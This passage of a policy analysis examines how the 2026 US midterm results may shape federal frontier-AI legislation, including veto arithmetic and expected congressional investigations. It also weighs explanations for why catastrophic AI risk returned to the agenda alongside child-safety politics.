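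Commentators disagreed about how much AI mattered to the overall result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) instead points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and Trump's deportation policies. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). His view fits the polls in which people rank AI low unless prompted. Electricity prices could still have influenced votes, since voters may have counted them as a cost-of-living problem rather than an AI one.

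Hashim nevertheless expects the election to help frontier legislation. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Democrats will need to make fewer compromises and that members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's political funds. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while funds that favour AI safety did well.

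The argument about seats is stronger than the one about money. Leading the Future lost in a state that Democrats won during a landslide, so the loss is weak evidence of what the fund's spending can do in a normal year. Hashim assumed that Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats and need four Republicans to end debate. With 55 seats they would need five, which is still far easier than before.

Getting Trump's signature is the larger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats with 256 and 55 seats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Hashim thinks the defeat might lead Trump to change advisers and sign a bill he would once have refused, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

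WilmerHale also expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The firm advises companies facing congressional investigations, so it has an interest in predicting many of them, but Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) makes a similar forecast. The subjects WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate are quite different from those candidates ran on, and include exports of advanced chips to China, military uses of AI, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and how developers test models before release. Lawmakers are also likely to ask about staffing at the federal centre that tests models, which the administration has renamed again and whose name now includes "Super Intelligence".

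Candidates talked about jobs, household bills and chatbots because voters cared about them, but the federal agenda also depends on committees, security agencies and events. This difference between the campaign and the agenda weakens the argument that voters' concern for children determines how much time Congress spends on catastrophic risk.

### Why frontier risk came back

The timing supports the explanation that new abilities acted as focusing events. The White House considered reviewing models after Mythos, and Lieu introduced his bill after the OpenAI incident. Under Birkland's definition, neither event had to cause a catastrophe to count. The September alarm fits less well, because a resignation and warnings from executives are closer to the extinction statement of 2023 than to an accident. A Senate bill was also nearly ready for introduction on 10 September, so work on it must have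 begun before Coxon's announcement that week, and his resignation can at most have sped it up.

Child-safety politics may have helped by keeping people and laws in place until those events happened. Cruz and Klobuchar had written the Take It Down Act together before they worked on the Senate draft. Hawley and Blumenthal had sponsored both the GUARD Act and a 2025 bill on testing advanced models. More importantly, the alliance that defeated the moratorium had protected the states' power to pass frontier laws. CSIS finds that the core of those laws inspired a possible federal bill, and without the laws in California, New York and Illinois, Congress would have had fewer tested provisions to borrow.

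But the alliance seems unlikely to have driven the revival. The export directive needed no coalition, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws, which child-safety groups had spent a year defending. The draft shares the phrase "duty of care" with the Kids Online Safety Act, but that is weak evidence that senators took it from the Act, because courts have used the concept in negligence cases for generations.

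A third possibility is that the two subjects were handled separately, catastrophic risk by the security agencies and child safety by the legislatures. This describes April to June very well. While officials were testing models and restricting foreigners' access to them, states were passing chatbot laws and the House was negotiating the KIDS Act, and neither effort seems to have affected the other. Illinois is an exception, since its legislature passed a frontier law in the same months.

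From July the separation broke down in Congress too. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the department whose researchers test frontier models and handles much of the legislation on children's online safety. Cruz had to choose between the two subjects when he planned his summer markup. A Democrat will probably face the same choice after the new Congress meets on 3 January, with more votes for both kinds of bill but no more committee time to consider them.
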